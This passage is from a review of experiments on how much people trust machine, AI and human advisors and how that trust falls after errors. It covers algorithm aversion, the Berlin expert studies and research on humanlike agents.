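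The size of the effect varied a good deal. The published test statistics can be used to calculate the correlation between betting on the model and having seen both forecasters, as opposed to never having seen the model. It is −0.38 in the first admissions study, −0.23 in the one with another person's forecasts, and −0.12 and −0.15 in the airline studies. If one counts only those participants who saw the model do better than the human, the correlations shrink to −0.29, −0.15, −0.09 and −0.11, and the −0.09 is not statistically significant.

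Some participants still bet on the model after seeing its errors. In the larger airline study, among participants who thought the model more likely than they were to predict a rank perfectly, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it perform, and 55% did if they had.

Participants in the first admissions study may have found it hard to see that the model was better. Its forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average and their own $1.38, which means the model came within 5 percentiles about 18% of the time and the participants 14%. Over 15 practice forecasts, that is 2.7 hits against 2.1, a difference few people would notice. For 29 of the 90 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, the model did not even have the lower average error. In the airline task, the model made about half as much error as people did, and seeing its forecasts had a smaller effect. But the airline studies also used online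 participants and a single paid forecast, so the model's clearer lead may not be the reason for the smaller effect.

### Did confidence in the model fall further?

Participants also rated their confidence in both forecasters from 1 to 5. These ratings allow a comparison of the two drops in confidence, although the drops are differences between groups, not changes within the same people. The table shows average confidence in each forecaster among participants who had not seen its forecasts and those who had, calculated from the published group means.

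| Study | Model, unseen and seen | Human, unseen and seen | Model's drop minus human's drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, model or oneself | 3.10, 2.56 | 2.65, 2.57 | 0.46 |
| Airlines, model or oneself | 3.49, 3.32 | 2.96, 2.96 | 0.17 |
| Airlines, larger repeat | 3.68, 3.35 | 2.88, 2.84 | 0.29 |
| Admissions, model or another person | 3.29, 2.86 | 3.06, 2.88 | 0.25 |

The last row closely resembles the invented case A, in which trust in the machine starts higher, falls further and ends level with trust in the person. Confidence in the other person also fell significantly, so the relevant figure is the difference between the two drops, 0.25. The published statistics give it a margin of roughly 0.22 either way, so the difference is probably real but may be very small. The difference of 0.17 in the first airline study could be due to chance.

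Other answers from the same participants look less like harsh judgement. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the forecasting model to place 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to place 16.7. People who had seen only the model's forecasts expected it to place 15.2, and people who had seen only their own expected to place 8.4. Both estimates were about half the control group's. The simple updating model predicts this equal proportional drop, and the estimate for the forecasting model fell by more states only because it started higher.

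Participants who had seen only the model also lowered their estimate for themselves, to 9.1, presumably because they had learned from its errors that the task was hard. They still expected the model to get 1.7 times as many states exactly right as they would, close to the control group's 1.8 times. If participants had bet according to their beliefs about accuracy, seeing the model should have changed their bets very little.

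People's estimates of the model's accuracy also stayed far too high after they had seen it make errors. In the study with another person's forecasts, the control group thought the model would come within 5 percentiles 53% of the time. Those who had seen only the model said 38%, and it actually did so about 18% of the time. Seeing errors therefore made people's estimates more accurate but their bets worse. They had lost some of their overconfidence in the model but kept most of their overconfidence in the human.

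Part of the explanation is that most people who were equally confident in both forecasters bet on the human. People therefore generally need to be clearly more confident in the model to choose it, and even a justified drop in confidence can remove that lead. Self-confidence matters too. In a study where everyone saw both forecasters, Dietvorst and colleagues paid one group for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than the others had. Members of that group were no less confident in the model than other participants, but they were more confident in themselves, and fewer of them chose the model. This fits the account given by Dzindolet's group, in which people compare an aid with themselves.

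### How algorithm aversion differs from the schema

Algorithm aversion and the perfect automation schema both describe people who start with high expectations of a machine and turn away from it after it errs. However, Dietvorst and colleagues did not measure all-or-none belief, and their participants did not expect perfection. They expected 30 perfect ranks out of 50, which was wildly optimistic but still allowed for 20 misses.

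In every group of the larger airline study, participants rated the model as more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction. These ratings did not support another explanation the researchers considered, that people choose human forecasts because they think a human is more likely to be exactly right.

Participants' beliefs about learning may matter more. They thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this has a reason to forgive a person's error but not a machine's, because the person may do better next time. The belief was reasonable for a fixed statistical formula, though participants apparently gave themselves a little too much credit for learning. The researchers presented these ratings as exploratory and did not test whether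 changing the belief would change the bets.

If the belief is the cause, aversion should weaken when people can correct the machine. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can slightly modify its forecasts. This result is consistent with the belief being the cause, but a wish to keep some control would also explain it. Dzindolet's group had suggested that wish as one reason for self-reliance.

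### How well the finding has held up

The larger airline study, with 1,036 participants, was a direct replication. Dietvorst and colleagues ran it to rule out chance, because some similar studies before the first airline study had given weaker results. The effect appeared again, at about the same modest size.

Research on whether people prefer human advice in general has been less consistent. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes studies in which people relied on friends more than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes, and in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation of an operation more often than a computer's. But on logic problems, people agreed more with the same argument when it came from a computer. The paper itself concludes that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. This is consistent with the 2015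 experiments, whose control groups also had more confidence in the model than in the human before seeing it err. Both findings concern trust before any error and do not show how far it falls afterwards.

Logg and colleagues cite the 2002 and 2015 papers as evidence that people who have seen an algorithm err rely more on human judgement. But the human judgement was mostly the participant's own. The Oklahoma students chose between their aid and themselves, as did participants in four of Dietvorst and colleagues' five studies. People tend to judge themselves generously, so they may prefer their own opinion to a machine's without preferring a colleague's. Only Dietvorst and colleagues' last study offered a choice between the model and another person. Its participants were more willing to bet on the model than those who chose between the model and themselves, though this compares separate studies.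 The study supports the claim that people judge a machine more harshly than another person, but by a fairly small margin.

### What a label can show

The human forecasts in the 2015 studies really came from humans, so these were not strictly labelled-advice experiments. The human forecasts were also worse than the model's, which makes it more striking that confidence in the human fell less, but it also means that participants were reacting to different errors. The soldier task can avoid this problem because "present" or "absent" looks the same on the screen whether a human or a machine supplied it.

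The result still depends on the label. "The previous participant" is a novice who saw each slide for three quarters of a second, and students expected such a person to be wrong nearly a quarter of the time, so an error from that source confirms what they already thought. Rieger and colleagues later used both expert and novice labels, which separates low expectations of a beginner from leniency towards people. The participants were also a narrow group: those in Oklahoma were students, and those in the 2015 laboratory studies averaged 21 to 24 years of age. None of them would be held responsible for missing a knife or giving a business school place to the wrong applicant.

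People must also believe the label. A student who sees the "previous participant" miss a soldier in plain view and then find one that is almost invisible may suspect that a computer is producing the answers. If enough students suspect this, both groups are in effect judging a machine, and the results will show equal forgiveness even if people forgive humans and machines differently. An experimenter can ask about such doubts afterwards, or can use a real person's answers, as Dietvorst and colleagues did. Real answers remove most of the suspicion, but the advice then differs between the two labels unless the "machine" gives the person's answers too, and then people may doubt the machine label.

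## Experiments that compare machines with human experts and novices

The best-known early experiments compared a machine with another beginner, but a baggage screener's colleague is more likely to be trained. Between November 2020 and April 2021, researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin ran three online experiments in which the human advisor was an expert.

### One error in ten recommendations

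Each experiment had between 268 and 281 participants after exclusions. Participants first saw three past cases, each with a decision that had turned out to be correct. They then learned that an AI, a decision support system or an experienced colleague would help them with ten decisions. The researchers described the AI as an innovative technology based on neural networks, the decision support system as an established program with a fixed algorithm, and the colleague as someone who had handled many earlier cases. They told all participants that the support was more than 90% reliable.

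In the first experiment, participants assessed loan applications from fictional people. In the second, they estimated how much of a simulated X-ray image was bright enough to suggest malignant tissue. The third used nearly the same visual task but involved no patients. Participants estimated how much of a container at a chemical plant was reactive, with orange pixels among blue ones showing the reactive part.

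All ten recommendations were correct for half of the participants, but the seventh was obviously wrong for the other half. In that case, the support recommended a full loan for someone with no job and a lot of debt, or estimated that an image was 8% bright (or orange) when it was 59%. After the tenth decision, participants rated their trust in the support from 0 to 100 and estimated its reliability.

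| Task | Trust in human expert | Trust in AI | Trust in decision support system | Estimated reliability, all kinds of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.73 | 76.35 | 78.31 | 84.66% |
| X-ray images | 82.60 | 65.74 | 69.57 | 77.04% |
| Chemical plant | 78.75 | 66.75 | 67.13 | 74.64% |

People trusted the expert more than either machine in all three tasks, and whether the machine was an AI or a conventional program made almost no difference. The error lowered trust, though in the loan task the drop was only about four points (from 81.48 to 77.71) and just short of statistical significance. None of the experiments found a difference between the machines and the expert in how much trust fell after the error.

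Participants underestimated reliability, which was 90% for those who saw the error and 100% for the rest. Even those who saw ten correct loan recommendations out of ten estimated it at only 86%. In the loan task, participants underestimated the expert about as much as they underestimated the machines. The perfect automation schema, a common explanation for why people underestimate automated aids, can't explain why they also underestimated a human expert, because it is a belief about machines.

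The loan task also shows that trust in the expert depended on more than perceived accuracy. Participants rated the three kinds of support about equally reliable and departed from their recommendations about equally, yet reported more trust in the human. Perceived responsibility may explain the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants agreed more that the human took responsibility for their actions (5.08) than that the AI (3.66) or the decision support system (3.40) did.

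The preference reversed when participants imagined being assessed themselves. Asked whether they would want such an advisor alone to judge their own loan application, they gave the human 2.79 out of 7, the AI 3.68 and the decision support system 3.93. The researchers suggest that people who are being judged care more about consistency and freedom from personal bias. But in all three experiments every average was below the midpoint of the scale, so participants were not keen to have either a human or a machine judge them alone.

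The Berlin experiments are a weaker test of the schema than they may seem, because participants were told that every advisor was more than 90% reliable. Dzindolet's students, by contrast, expected about 14 errors from the machine and 46 from the person. If a machine's error reduces trust more because people expected more of the machine, an experiment that gives everyone the same expectation should find no larger loss of trust in the machine. All-or-none belief should still have produced a larger loss, because it is about what an error means, not how many to expect.

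### Adding a novice

Rieger and colleagues, a team that included the researchers from the three Berlin experiments, then compared an AI with both an expert and a novice in a simulated X-ray task. Each participant had one advisor throughout, which gave perfect support at first, then made mistakes, then was perfect again. Trust and perceived reliability were highest for the expert, lower for the AI and lowest for the novice. Trust, perceived reliability and use of the advice all fell when the advisor made mistakes and rose again afterwards. Forgiveness did not differ between the three advisors.

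The ranking may explain why earlier researchers thought that people expect more of machines than of humans, since they had asked about a human who was a beginner. In a 1997 chapter called "The Turing Effect", Lerch, Prietula and Kulik had already found that people receiving advice had more confidence in a human expert than in an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. The explanation also fits *Putting a human in the loop*, in which people could delegate a decision to an algorithm or to "another human" with no special expertise. Although they knew that the two were equally accurate, 66% chose the algorithm.

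The expert-or-novice explanation shows why trust in the machine started higher in the early experiments and lower in the Berlin ones, but not why the early machines seemed to lose more trust after errors. If people forgive a novice, an expert and an AI equally, the students in Oklahoma should have continued to prefer the contrast detector to the previous participant. Instead, they underused the detector more. Either some other difference between the old and new experiments accounts for this, or one of the two findings is wrong.

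### Other differences between the old and new experiments

People have had two more decades of experience with software that fails, and may no longer expect it to be nearly perfect. This would explain both a smaller drop in trust and a lower starting level, so in that respect it is a better explanation than the expert-or-novice one. Experience with chatbots cannot be the reason, because the three Berlin experiments ended well before ChatGPT was released.

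Recent studies don't show a clear trend either. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) found that participants at first preferred an algorithmic financial advisor to a human one. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), participants found ethical advice from GPT-4 about as useful as advice from a *New York Times* columnist. *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people still find health advice from nurses more credible than advice from AI. The best test would be to repeat the camouflaged-soldier experiment with today's students and the original instructions.

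How much more people trust an expert than a machine depends on the task. In the Berlin experiments, people trusted the expert more than the AI by 8 points for loans, 12 for the chemical plant and 17 for X-rays. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* also describes a stronger preference for human experts in health care than in finance. The Berlin researchers had chosen the chemical plant and X-ray tasks partly to check whether people would prefer machines for visual detection, as in the early experiments, but participants trusted the expert more in both.

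Trust may depend more on who is judging the advice than on the task. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated diagnostic advice more highly when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human radiologist. AuntMinnie's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, a trade press report on the same study, adds that this was true of both radiologists and physicians from other specialties. The Berlin study found the opposite on a very similar task. All the advice was correct, so the X-ray study cannot show whether physicians would forgive the AI's errors.

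The number and timing of errors may affect how far trust drops. The students in Oklahoma saw an aid err many times over 200 slides. Participants in the three Berlin experiments saw one error, then three correct recommendations, before they gave their only trust rating. Trust in the machines could have fallen further and recovered by then. Rieger and colleagues' later design is less open to this objection because it took separate measurements for each phase. Freel (2025) notes that people may give recent events more weight and that severe errors may damage trust more than minor ones, although some research suggests that any noticeable error does about the same harm.

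The Berlin participants were also online workers who earned £1.40 for about ten minutes, with nothing at stake in the decisions. The researchers excluded 77 people, about 17% of those who saw the obviously wrong recommendation, because they had followed it exactly. The researchers could not tell whether these people were inattentive or too trusting. The exclusion was reasonable, but it removed some of the people whose trust in the advisor was least affected by errors. If such people were more common with one kind of advisor than another, excluding them could hide or create a difference in forgiveness.

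Professionals do not necessarily judge machines more harshly. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI had given it. This looks like the opposite of what the schema predicts, but teachers who left the grade alone may not have recognised it as a mistake, so the result may not show that they forgave the AI's error.

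### How much "no difference" can establish

An experiment that finds no significant difference in forgiveness may have been too small to detect one, so the result does not show that forgiveness is equal. The Berlin experiments were large enough to detect moderate differences in overall trust between advisors, but a difference between two drops in trust is harder to measure because it combines the uncertainty of four averages.

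The published statistics imply that individual trust ratings in the X-ray experiment had a standard deviation of about 20 points and that the error lowered trust by about 6 points on average. With around 45 people in each condition, the difference between the expert's drop and the AI's has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. If the AI had really lost 9 points and the expert 3, the experiment would probably not have detected the difference. Pooling all three experiments reduces the margin to about 6 points, which is still roughly as large as the average drop.

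An equivalence test is more useful. The researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter, say 5 points, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. Comparing one machine with one human this way would take about 2,200 people if the study used separate groups for error and no error, as the Berlin experiments did. This assumes that forgiveness really is equal and that the researcher wants an 80% chance of showing it.

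Measuring the same people before and after the error requires far fewer participants, because it removes differences in how high people generally rate. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, about 220 people would be enough. Rieger and colleagues followed the same participants through all three phases, so for a given sample size their finding of equal forgiveness is stronger evidence than the earlier findings.

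Researchers who don't run an equivalence test can at least report how large an effect they might have missed. *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids* does this for an experiment that described a medical program to some people as an AI, to others in humanlike terms and to the rest in neither way. Average trust in the three groups was 4.50, 4.50 and 4.51 on a scale from 1 to 7. The paper reports an 80% chance of detecting an effect that explained 1.8% of the variation in trust, which gives a rough upper limit on any effect the study missed.

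In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), a technician's failure significantly lowered trust in the technician but not in the AI. This does not show that people forgive AI more readily than humans. The paper does not conclude that the effect was larger for the human, because it did not test the two effects against each other. Trust in the AI may have fallen almost as much without the drop being statistically significant. The failure was also the technician's, so people had less reason to blame the AI.

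### Newer comparisons with AI

In several later studies, people again trusted machines less but did not clearly penalize them more for mistakes. *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (Kares, 2023) examined hiring and bonus decisions and showed some participants a shortlist of mostly men, as a sign of possible bias. Participants trusted fully automated decisions less, but the type of support did not affect how they perceived the violation. Kox (2025) also found no differences between human and robotic partners in a study of explanations for running into a hazard.

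In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 people to imagine taking advice about airline tickets, a winter jacket or shares. Overall, participants were more willing to use a human expert again than an algorithm, but not specifically after following bad advice. With only about 50 people in each condition and no real losses, the study could easily have missed a slightly greater reluctance to reuse the algorithm after bad advice.

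A summary by OwnYourAI reports a contrary result, even with a human expert. After a noticeable error and an apology, people's reliance on an AI's advice fell more than their reliance on the expert's, but their stated confidence did not. If the summary is accurate, studies that measure only stated trust could miss a larger drop in reliance on the AI. However, both advisors apologised, so people may have judged the errors alike but found the AI's apology less convincing.

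The clearest recent evidence for a larger drop comes from a study that used conversations instead of one-line recommendations. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with either a large language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) or another participant. In the first four conversations, this advisor argued for the correct answer either every time or half the time, and people learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the advisor argued against the person's original answer, whatever it was.

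An AI with a perfect record persuaded people 90% of the time, and one with a mixed record 55%. Human advisors persuaded people 51% of the time with a perfect record and 45% with a mixed one. The AI's drop was larger by a statistically significant margin, and its higher starting point alone doesn't explain this, since the AI lost 39% of its persuasive success and the humans lost 12%. Part of the AI's 35-point gap, however, came from the benefit of a perfect record. In comparable first conversations, before the AI had a record, it persuaded people 74% of the time, so a perfect record added 16 points and a mixed record took away 19. Even with a mixed record, the AI was more persuasive than the humans.

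People were probably not reacting to the idea of a machine. Jones and colleagues called every advisor simply "an advisor". Nearly everyone who talked to the AI recognised it, but 53% of those who talked to a person also thought they were talking to an AI, and that belief made no significant difference to how often the person persuaded them. The human advisors were lay people who often had to defend an answer they did not believe. People may have given them little credit for a good record because their explanations were poor even when their answers were right. Jones and colleagues also suggest that people may see AI as more deterministic, and therefore treat its past performance as a better guide to what it will do next. Giving both advisors the same scripted arguments, and clearly labelling each as human or AI, would help distinguish between these possibilities.

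Han and Ko's study shows why an experiment on errors needs to include a human advisor for comparison. They found that trust dropped substantially after a single error and concluded that trust in AI is more sensitive to errors than trust between people. But only their first experiment compared a human advisor with an algorithm. The second, which included the error, varied the accuracy of the advice and whether an explanation followed, so it shows that errors damage trust in an AI but doesn't show that a human advisor would have lost less trust.

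### What people call the machine

The "machines" in these experiments have included a contrast detector, a statistical model, an AI and a decision support system, and people may not react to them all in the same way. Candrian and Scherer (2023) tested this in *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* by giving all participants the same forecasts, but telling some that they came from an "algorithmic" system that followed rules and others that they came from an "AI" that learned from data.

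In the first of three experiments, 286 people predicted students' grades over 12 rounds. The system was almost perfect in every round except the sixth, when it was wrong by more than 20%. After the error, average trust was 67 out of 100 for the "AI" and 57 for the "algorithmic" system. Trust in the AI also recovered slightly faster.

Two more experiments, with 657 and 561 people, used price forecasts and found smaller gaps of between four and five points. The gaps remained after Candrian and Scherer accounted for trust before the error. This suggests that the name and description affected how far trust fell, as well as where it started.

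The likely reason is that people expect an algorithmic system to repeat its errors. Participants in the first experiment rated a similar error as more likely to recur in the algorithmic system, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and those who thought so were less satisfied with it. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants similarly believed that the statistical model was worse than people at learning from mistakes.

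Candrian and Scherer also argue that the gap disappears in harder tasks. Trust after the error differed significantly for forecasts of share prices (66 for the AI and 59 for the algorithm) but not for cryptocurrencies (68 and 65), which they had described as less predictable. However, the two gaps did not differ significantly from each other, so the trust ratings do not establish the claim. The satisfaction ratings support it somewhat better.

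None of the three experiments included a human advisor. They also changed the description along with the name, so calling the same program "AI" without claiming that it learns might have no effect. They still suggest a possible reason for the steep drops in the early experiments, which the comparison with a novice does not explain. People have little reason to expect a contrast detector or a fixed formula to improve after an error, but they might be more patient with an AI that learns, as they are with a person. The Berlin experiments do not support this idea, since the decision support system with its fixed algorithm did no worse after an error than the AI did. However, their margins were around ten points, so they were unlikely to detect a gap of four or five.

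## Screen-based experiments with more and less humanlike agents

If people are more patient with a program because they read that it learns from data, a face or a voice might make them even more patient. Several teams have tested this on computer screens, where the same wrong answer can come from a plain program, an animated figure or a person. The experiments grew out of an older disagreement about whether people treat computers as social partners.

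### Do people apply social rules to computers?

In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people apply the rules they learned for dealing with each other to computers. In one experiment by Nass's group, people rated a computer more kindly when it asked for the rating itself than when a different computer asked, as if they were being polite to it. They presumably knew that a computer has no feelings to hurt. On this view, social cues trigger social behaviour towards machines out of habit, even when people don't believe the machine is a person.

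*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025), a review of 53 studies, describes why humanlike features might raise trust. They make an agent seem familiar, so people need less effort to start dealing with it, and people tend to find a source more credible when it resembles the human sources they know.

Many automation researchers take the opposite view, that people respond to machines differently than they would to a person. The perfect automation schema is one such theory. Lee and See draw on both views. They argue that trust affects reliance on automation because people respond to technology socially, and that trust matters most when a system is too complicated to understand completely.

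Appel, von der Pütten and colleagues (2012), in *Does Humanity Matter?*, describe a similar disagreement in research on virtual characters. One side assumes that a real person will always have more social influence than an artificial character, while the other expects people to respond socially wherever there are social cues. The first view implies that if the baggage screener knows a talking face is a program, it can never keep as much trust as a colleague, however well it is designed. The second implies that a well-designed face could keep as much trust as a colleague.

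De Visser and colleagues hoped to settle the matter by treating humanlikeness as a scale, with a one-word program at the low end, a human at the high end and an avatar (an animated figure on the screen) in between. They applied this idea to how trust forms and breaks down, and how people repair it.

The proposal is attractive because, if it is true, both sides are right, but about different machines. But it is hard to refute unless researchers measure humanlikeness separately from trust. Otherwise, if an avatar loses trust as fast as a computer, supporters of the proposal can always say that the avatar wasn't humanlike enough.

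### Three experiments with advice that got worse

*Almost Human* reports three experiments in which advice from a computer, avatar or human gradually became less reliable. Trust broke down less with the more humanlike agents. This difference was larger when there was more uncertainty and largely disappeared when the researchers added humanlike behaviour meant to repair trust.

Ordinary learning does not obviously predict the result on uncertainty. Suppose a user who is right 60% of the time disagrees with an aid on a question with two possible answers, and never finds out who was right. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent. If the user expects the aid to be right 93% of the time, as the Oklahoma students expected of the contrast detector, the chance that the aid is wrong in this case is only 10%. If the user expects it to be right 77% of the time, as the students expected of a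 fellow student, the chance is 31%.

When people can't check the answers, then, the advisor they rated highest at the start should lose the least trust with each disagreement. If participants began by expecting more of the plain computer, uncertainty should have protected their trust in it, but in de Visser and colleagues' experiments uncertainty favoured the humanlike agents. Perhaps participants thought at least as well of those agents from the beginning, or gave them the benefit of the doubt for social reasons. Reeves and Nass's view would suggest the second explanation.

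The result on repair also favours that view. If a computer that behaves in a humanlike way after an error keeps nearly as much trust as a human does, people can't be reacting only to the knowledge that it is a computer. But humanlike repair behaviour may contain more than social cues. An apology, for instance, also tells the user that something went wrong, and a plain error message could do the same. (Later research has tested apologies and explanations separately.)

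### Trust that holds up when it should fall

The advice in De Visser and colleagues' experiments was getting worse, and people ought to trust worse advice less, so the "resilience" they reported may not be an advantage. *The World Is Not Enough*, a shorter paper the same group published earlier, in 2012, reported that people were better calibrated with more humanlike agents. The two claims seem to conflict at first, because users who keep trusting an agent as its advice gets worse would appear to be badly calibrated.

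Both can be true if people trust the plain computer too little after it starts making errors. The invented ratings below illustrate this using the reliability levels from Hapsari and colleagues' replication, rounded to whole numbers.

| Actual reliability | Trust in plain computer | Distance from reliability | Trust in humanlike agent | Distance from reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 10 | 85 | 15 |
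| 67% | 50 | 17 | 65 | 2 |
| 50% | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Average | 45 | 14 | 57.5 | 12 |

Trust in the humanlike agent falls by 55 points and trust in the computer by 80, so trust in the humanlike agent is more resilient. It is also closer on average to the agent's actual reliability. But at the last step, where the advice is always wrong, people trust the humanlike agent far too much. With other numbers, they could trust it too much at every step after the first. A flatter slope alone therefore doesn't show whether trust is better calibrated. One also needs to know whether people trusted the computer too little or too much.

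There is some reason to expect people to trust the computer too little. Participants in the Berlin experiments underestimated advisors that were right 90% or even 100% of the time. If people also underestimate a computer that is right two times out of three, a face that slows the loss of trust could bring their trust closer to the computer's actual reliability. This argument doesn't apply to an aid that is always wrong, because people can't trust it too little.

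In a design like this one, relying on the aid for too long can reduce accuracy much more than abandoning it too early. Suppose the four reliability levels each cover a quarter of the questions, and a person working alone would get 55% right. The best strategy is to follow the aid at the first two levels and ignore it afterwards, which gives 69% correct answers. Someone who gives up on the aid for good as soon as it starts to err gets 66%, 3 points below the best strategy. Someone who follows it to the end gets 54%, which is 15 points below the best strategy and slightly worse than working alone.

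*How Voice and Helpfulness Shape Perceptions in Human-Agent Teams* (2023) also argues that people are good at learning over time which agents to trust, but that an agent's resemblance to humans could slow this learning. It therefore predicted that people would trust an unhelpful human agent more than an unhelpful robotic one. On this account, trust in a humanlike agent is resilient because people take longer to notice that its advice is bad.

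The 2016 result supports the claim that people lose trust more slowly in humanlike agents, but not the stronger claim that humanlikeness makes trust more accurate, at least not over the whole range of reliability. Testing the stronger claim requires measuring how well people use the advice, and later experiments that did this found little evidence that a humanlike appearance helps.

### The attempt to replicate the result

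Hapsari and colleagues moved the experiment to a vocabulary lesson, a setting where people might really meet such agents. A computer, a smart speaker, a robot and a human each tutored all 60 participants. Half first watched a video introducing the agents. The researchers expected trust to fall as the tutors got worse, but to fall less for the more humanlike ones.

Trust declined differently across the tutors, but none showed clear resilience. Both can be true because trust can decline at different rates for reasons unrelated to forgiveness.

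The simple updating model shows one such reason. If the 96 words were divided equally among four tutors and four reliability levels, each tutor would have had six words at each level, and would have been right on six, about four, three and none of them at successive levels. Suppose a learner expects 93% reliability from a machine and 77% from a person, and gives each expectation the weight of ten trials. From the end of the first level to the end of the last, the learner's estimate of reliability falls from 96% to 66% for the machine and from 86% to 61% for the person. The drop is 30 points for the machine and 25 for the person, even though the learner gives every answer the same weight.

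The learner also still rates both tutors above 60% after six wrong answers in a row. In the model, a tutor's reliability is fixed, so old successes count as much as recent failures. If people reason this way, their trust will seem resilient whatever the tutor looks like. To lose trust faster, they would need to suspect that the tutor has changed, and six words give them little evidence of that.

Several features of the design could have hidden a real effect of humanlikeness. Each participant worked with all four tutors, which makes the comparison more precise, but participants who have seen one tutor go from perfect to useless may well expect the next one to do the same. The fourth tutor's first mistake would then surprise them less than it would surprise someone who works with only one agent.

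The choice of agents may also matter. *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a thesis on robots, chatbots and voice assistants, found that people see artificial agents' minds as similar to one another and distinct from human minds. If participants in the vocabulary lesson saw the computer, speaker and robot as three versions of the same thing, the experiment varied humanlikeness less than its four agents suggest. That would explain why the results for the machines were alike, but not why trust in the human tutor was not clearly resilient either, even though the effect should have been easiest to find there.

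In any experiment of this kind, trust in all the tutors may also end up near the bottom of the scale at the last step, when their advice is always wrong. Trust then falls most for the tutor that started highest, whether or not people are less forgiving of it. Differences in forgiveness are easier to see in the middle steps, when the advice is still right half or two-thirds of the time.

A single failed replication with a new task shows that the effect does not always appear when advice gets worse and the agents differ in humanlikeness, but it does not refute the 2016 experiments. Some of the same researchers returned to the question in 2026, using robots.

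### An aid that fails and then recovers

Reliability only went down in those experiments, so continuing to trust the aid could never help participants later. In *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*, Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022) used a partner whose reliability recovered. Online participants in Japan solved 36 problems with a partner shown in a picture, either an AI, a social robot with a humanlike body or a human. The partner was right on the first twelve problems, wrong on the next twelve and right on the last twelve. Some participants did mental arithmetic, and others judged which emotion a photographed face expressed. All of them rated their trust from 1 to 7 before starting and after every four problems.

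During the first twelve problems, participants trusted the AI more than the human. The change in trust after the first four wrong answers differed significantly between the AI and the human, apparently because trust in the AI fell further. This resembles the invented case A, in which trust in the machine starts higher and falls more. The robot's results were between those of the AI and the human, as de Visser and colleagues' scale would predict. Maehigashi and colleagues suggest that a humanlike body might reduce both excessive trust and excessive distrust.

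The AI's higher starting point probably explains only part of the difference. In the updating model, with the same starting expectations as before, the AI would lose about 15 points and the human about 14 after twelve right answers followed by four wrong ones. The observed difference is about half a standard deviation, which is probably more than the model's one point in a hundred. The difference could reflect all-or-none belief, or weaker starting expectations of an AI that nobody had used before.

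The evidence is not strong, however. The overall comparison of the three drops was only just statistically significant (the published statistics imply a *p*-value of about 0.049, against the usual limit of 0.05). Maehigashi and colleagues also recruited 258 people but analysed only 156. They used the first 26 in each of the six groups, replacing anyone with unusual accuracy, because an earlier calculation had shown that 26 would be enough. Including the remaining participants would have made the estimates more precise and, with a result so close to the limit, might have changed the conclusion.

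The robot's position is even less certain. Its drop did not differ significantly from the AI's or the human's, so it could be halfway between them or the same as either one. If it were halfway, confirming that it differed from the AI's would take about 270 people per partner, and the analysis had 52.

The value of resilience also depends on whether the partner recovers. In this design, anyone who kept following the partner repeated its twelve wrong answers but could then benefit from the last twelve, when it was right again, which someone who had given up for good would miss. Following throughout helps more if a person would do worse alone. It gives 67% correct answers, which is almost the same as the 70% from giving up at once for someone who would get 55% right alone, but better than the 60% for someone who would get only 40% right alone.

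### Ratings of trust and use of advice

De Visser and colleagues' account of resilience concerns trust, but people can report more trust in a humanlike agent without behaving differently towards it. Kulms and Kopp (2019) found this in *More human-likeness, more trust?*. Participants worked on a cooperative task with a computer, a virtual character or a human that gave either good or mixed advice. They reported more trust in the more humanlike agents, but whether they adopted the advice depended only on how good it was.

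The higher ratings do not necessarily mean that people forgave the humanlike agents more. Each participant saw only one kind of agent, which gave either good or mixed advice, so greater resilience would appear as a smaller difference in ratings between good and mixed advice for the human than for the computer. A humanlike agent that is rated higher with both kinds of advice has an advantage in overall level, like the human expert in the invented case B.

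Older studies also suggest that faces have small effects. Carter and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Yee and others that combined 25 studies from 1996 to 2005. Adding a humanlike face accounted for about 2% of the variation in both people's ratings and behavioural measures. Making the face more realistic accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings and made no difference to behaviour. Yee and others were somewhat concerned that even these effects came from participants trying to behave as they thought the experimenters wanted.

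Later studies have had mixed results. In one that Carter and colleagues cite, a photograph of a young female doctor made younger users, but not older ones, trust a medical app more. Humanlike features did not affect how people relied on or paid attention to a simulated bomb disposal robot, a drone looking for potholes or an industrial robot. People trusted a computer tutor less when it was more humanlike, and an industrial robot less when it had a face they found distracting.

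Carter and colleagues think this inconsistency has a simple cause. In their model, people trust an aid to the extent that they can predict when it will fail, and a face doesn't help them do this. A face may raise their expectations at first, since they may assume that an aid with a human face has human abilities, but experience should soon correct the mistake. They cite a study in which novices placed more trust in robots with humanlike head movements until they understood what the robots could do.

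Their periscope experiment with 98 students tested the effect of a humanlike manner separately from that of useful information. Besides the avatar and the camera lens, it compared three voices: a monotone, one that rose and fell at random, and one that rose only on the part of the advice that was wrong. The random voice was as humanlike as the informative one but no more useful than the monotone.

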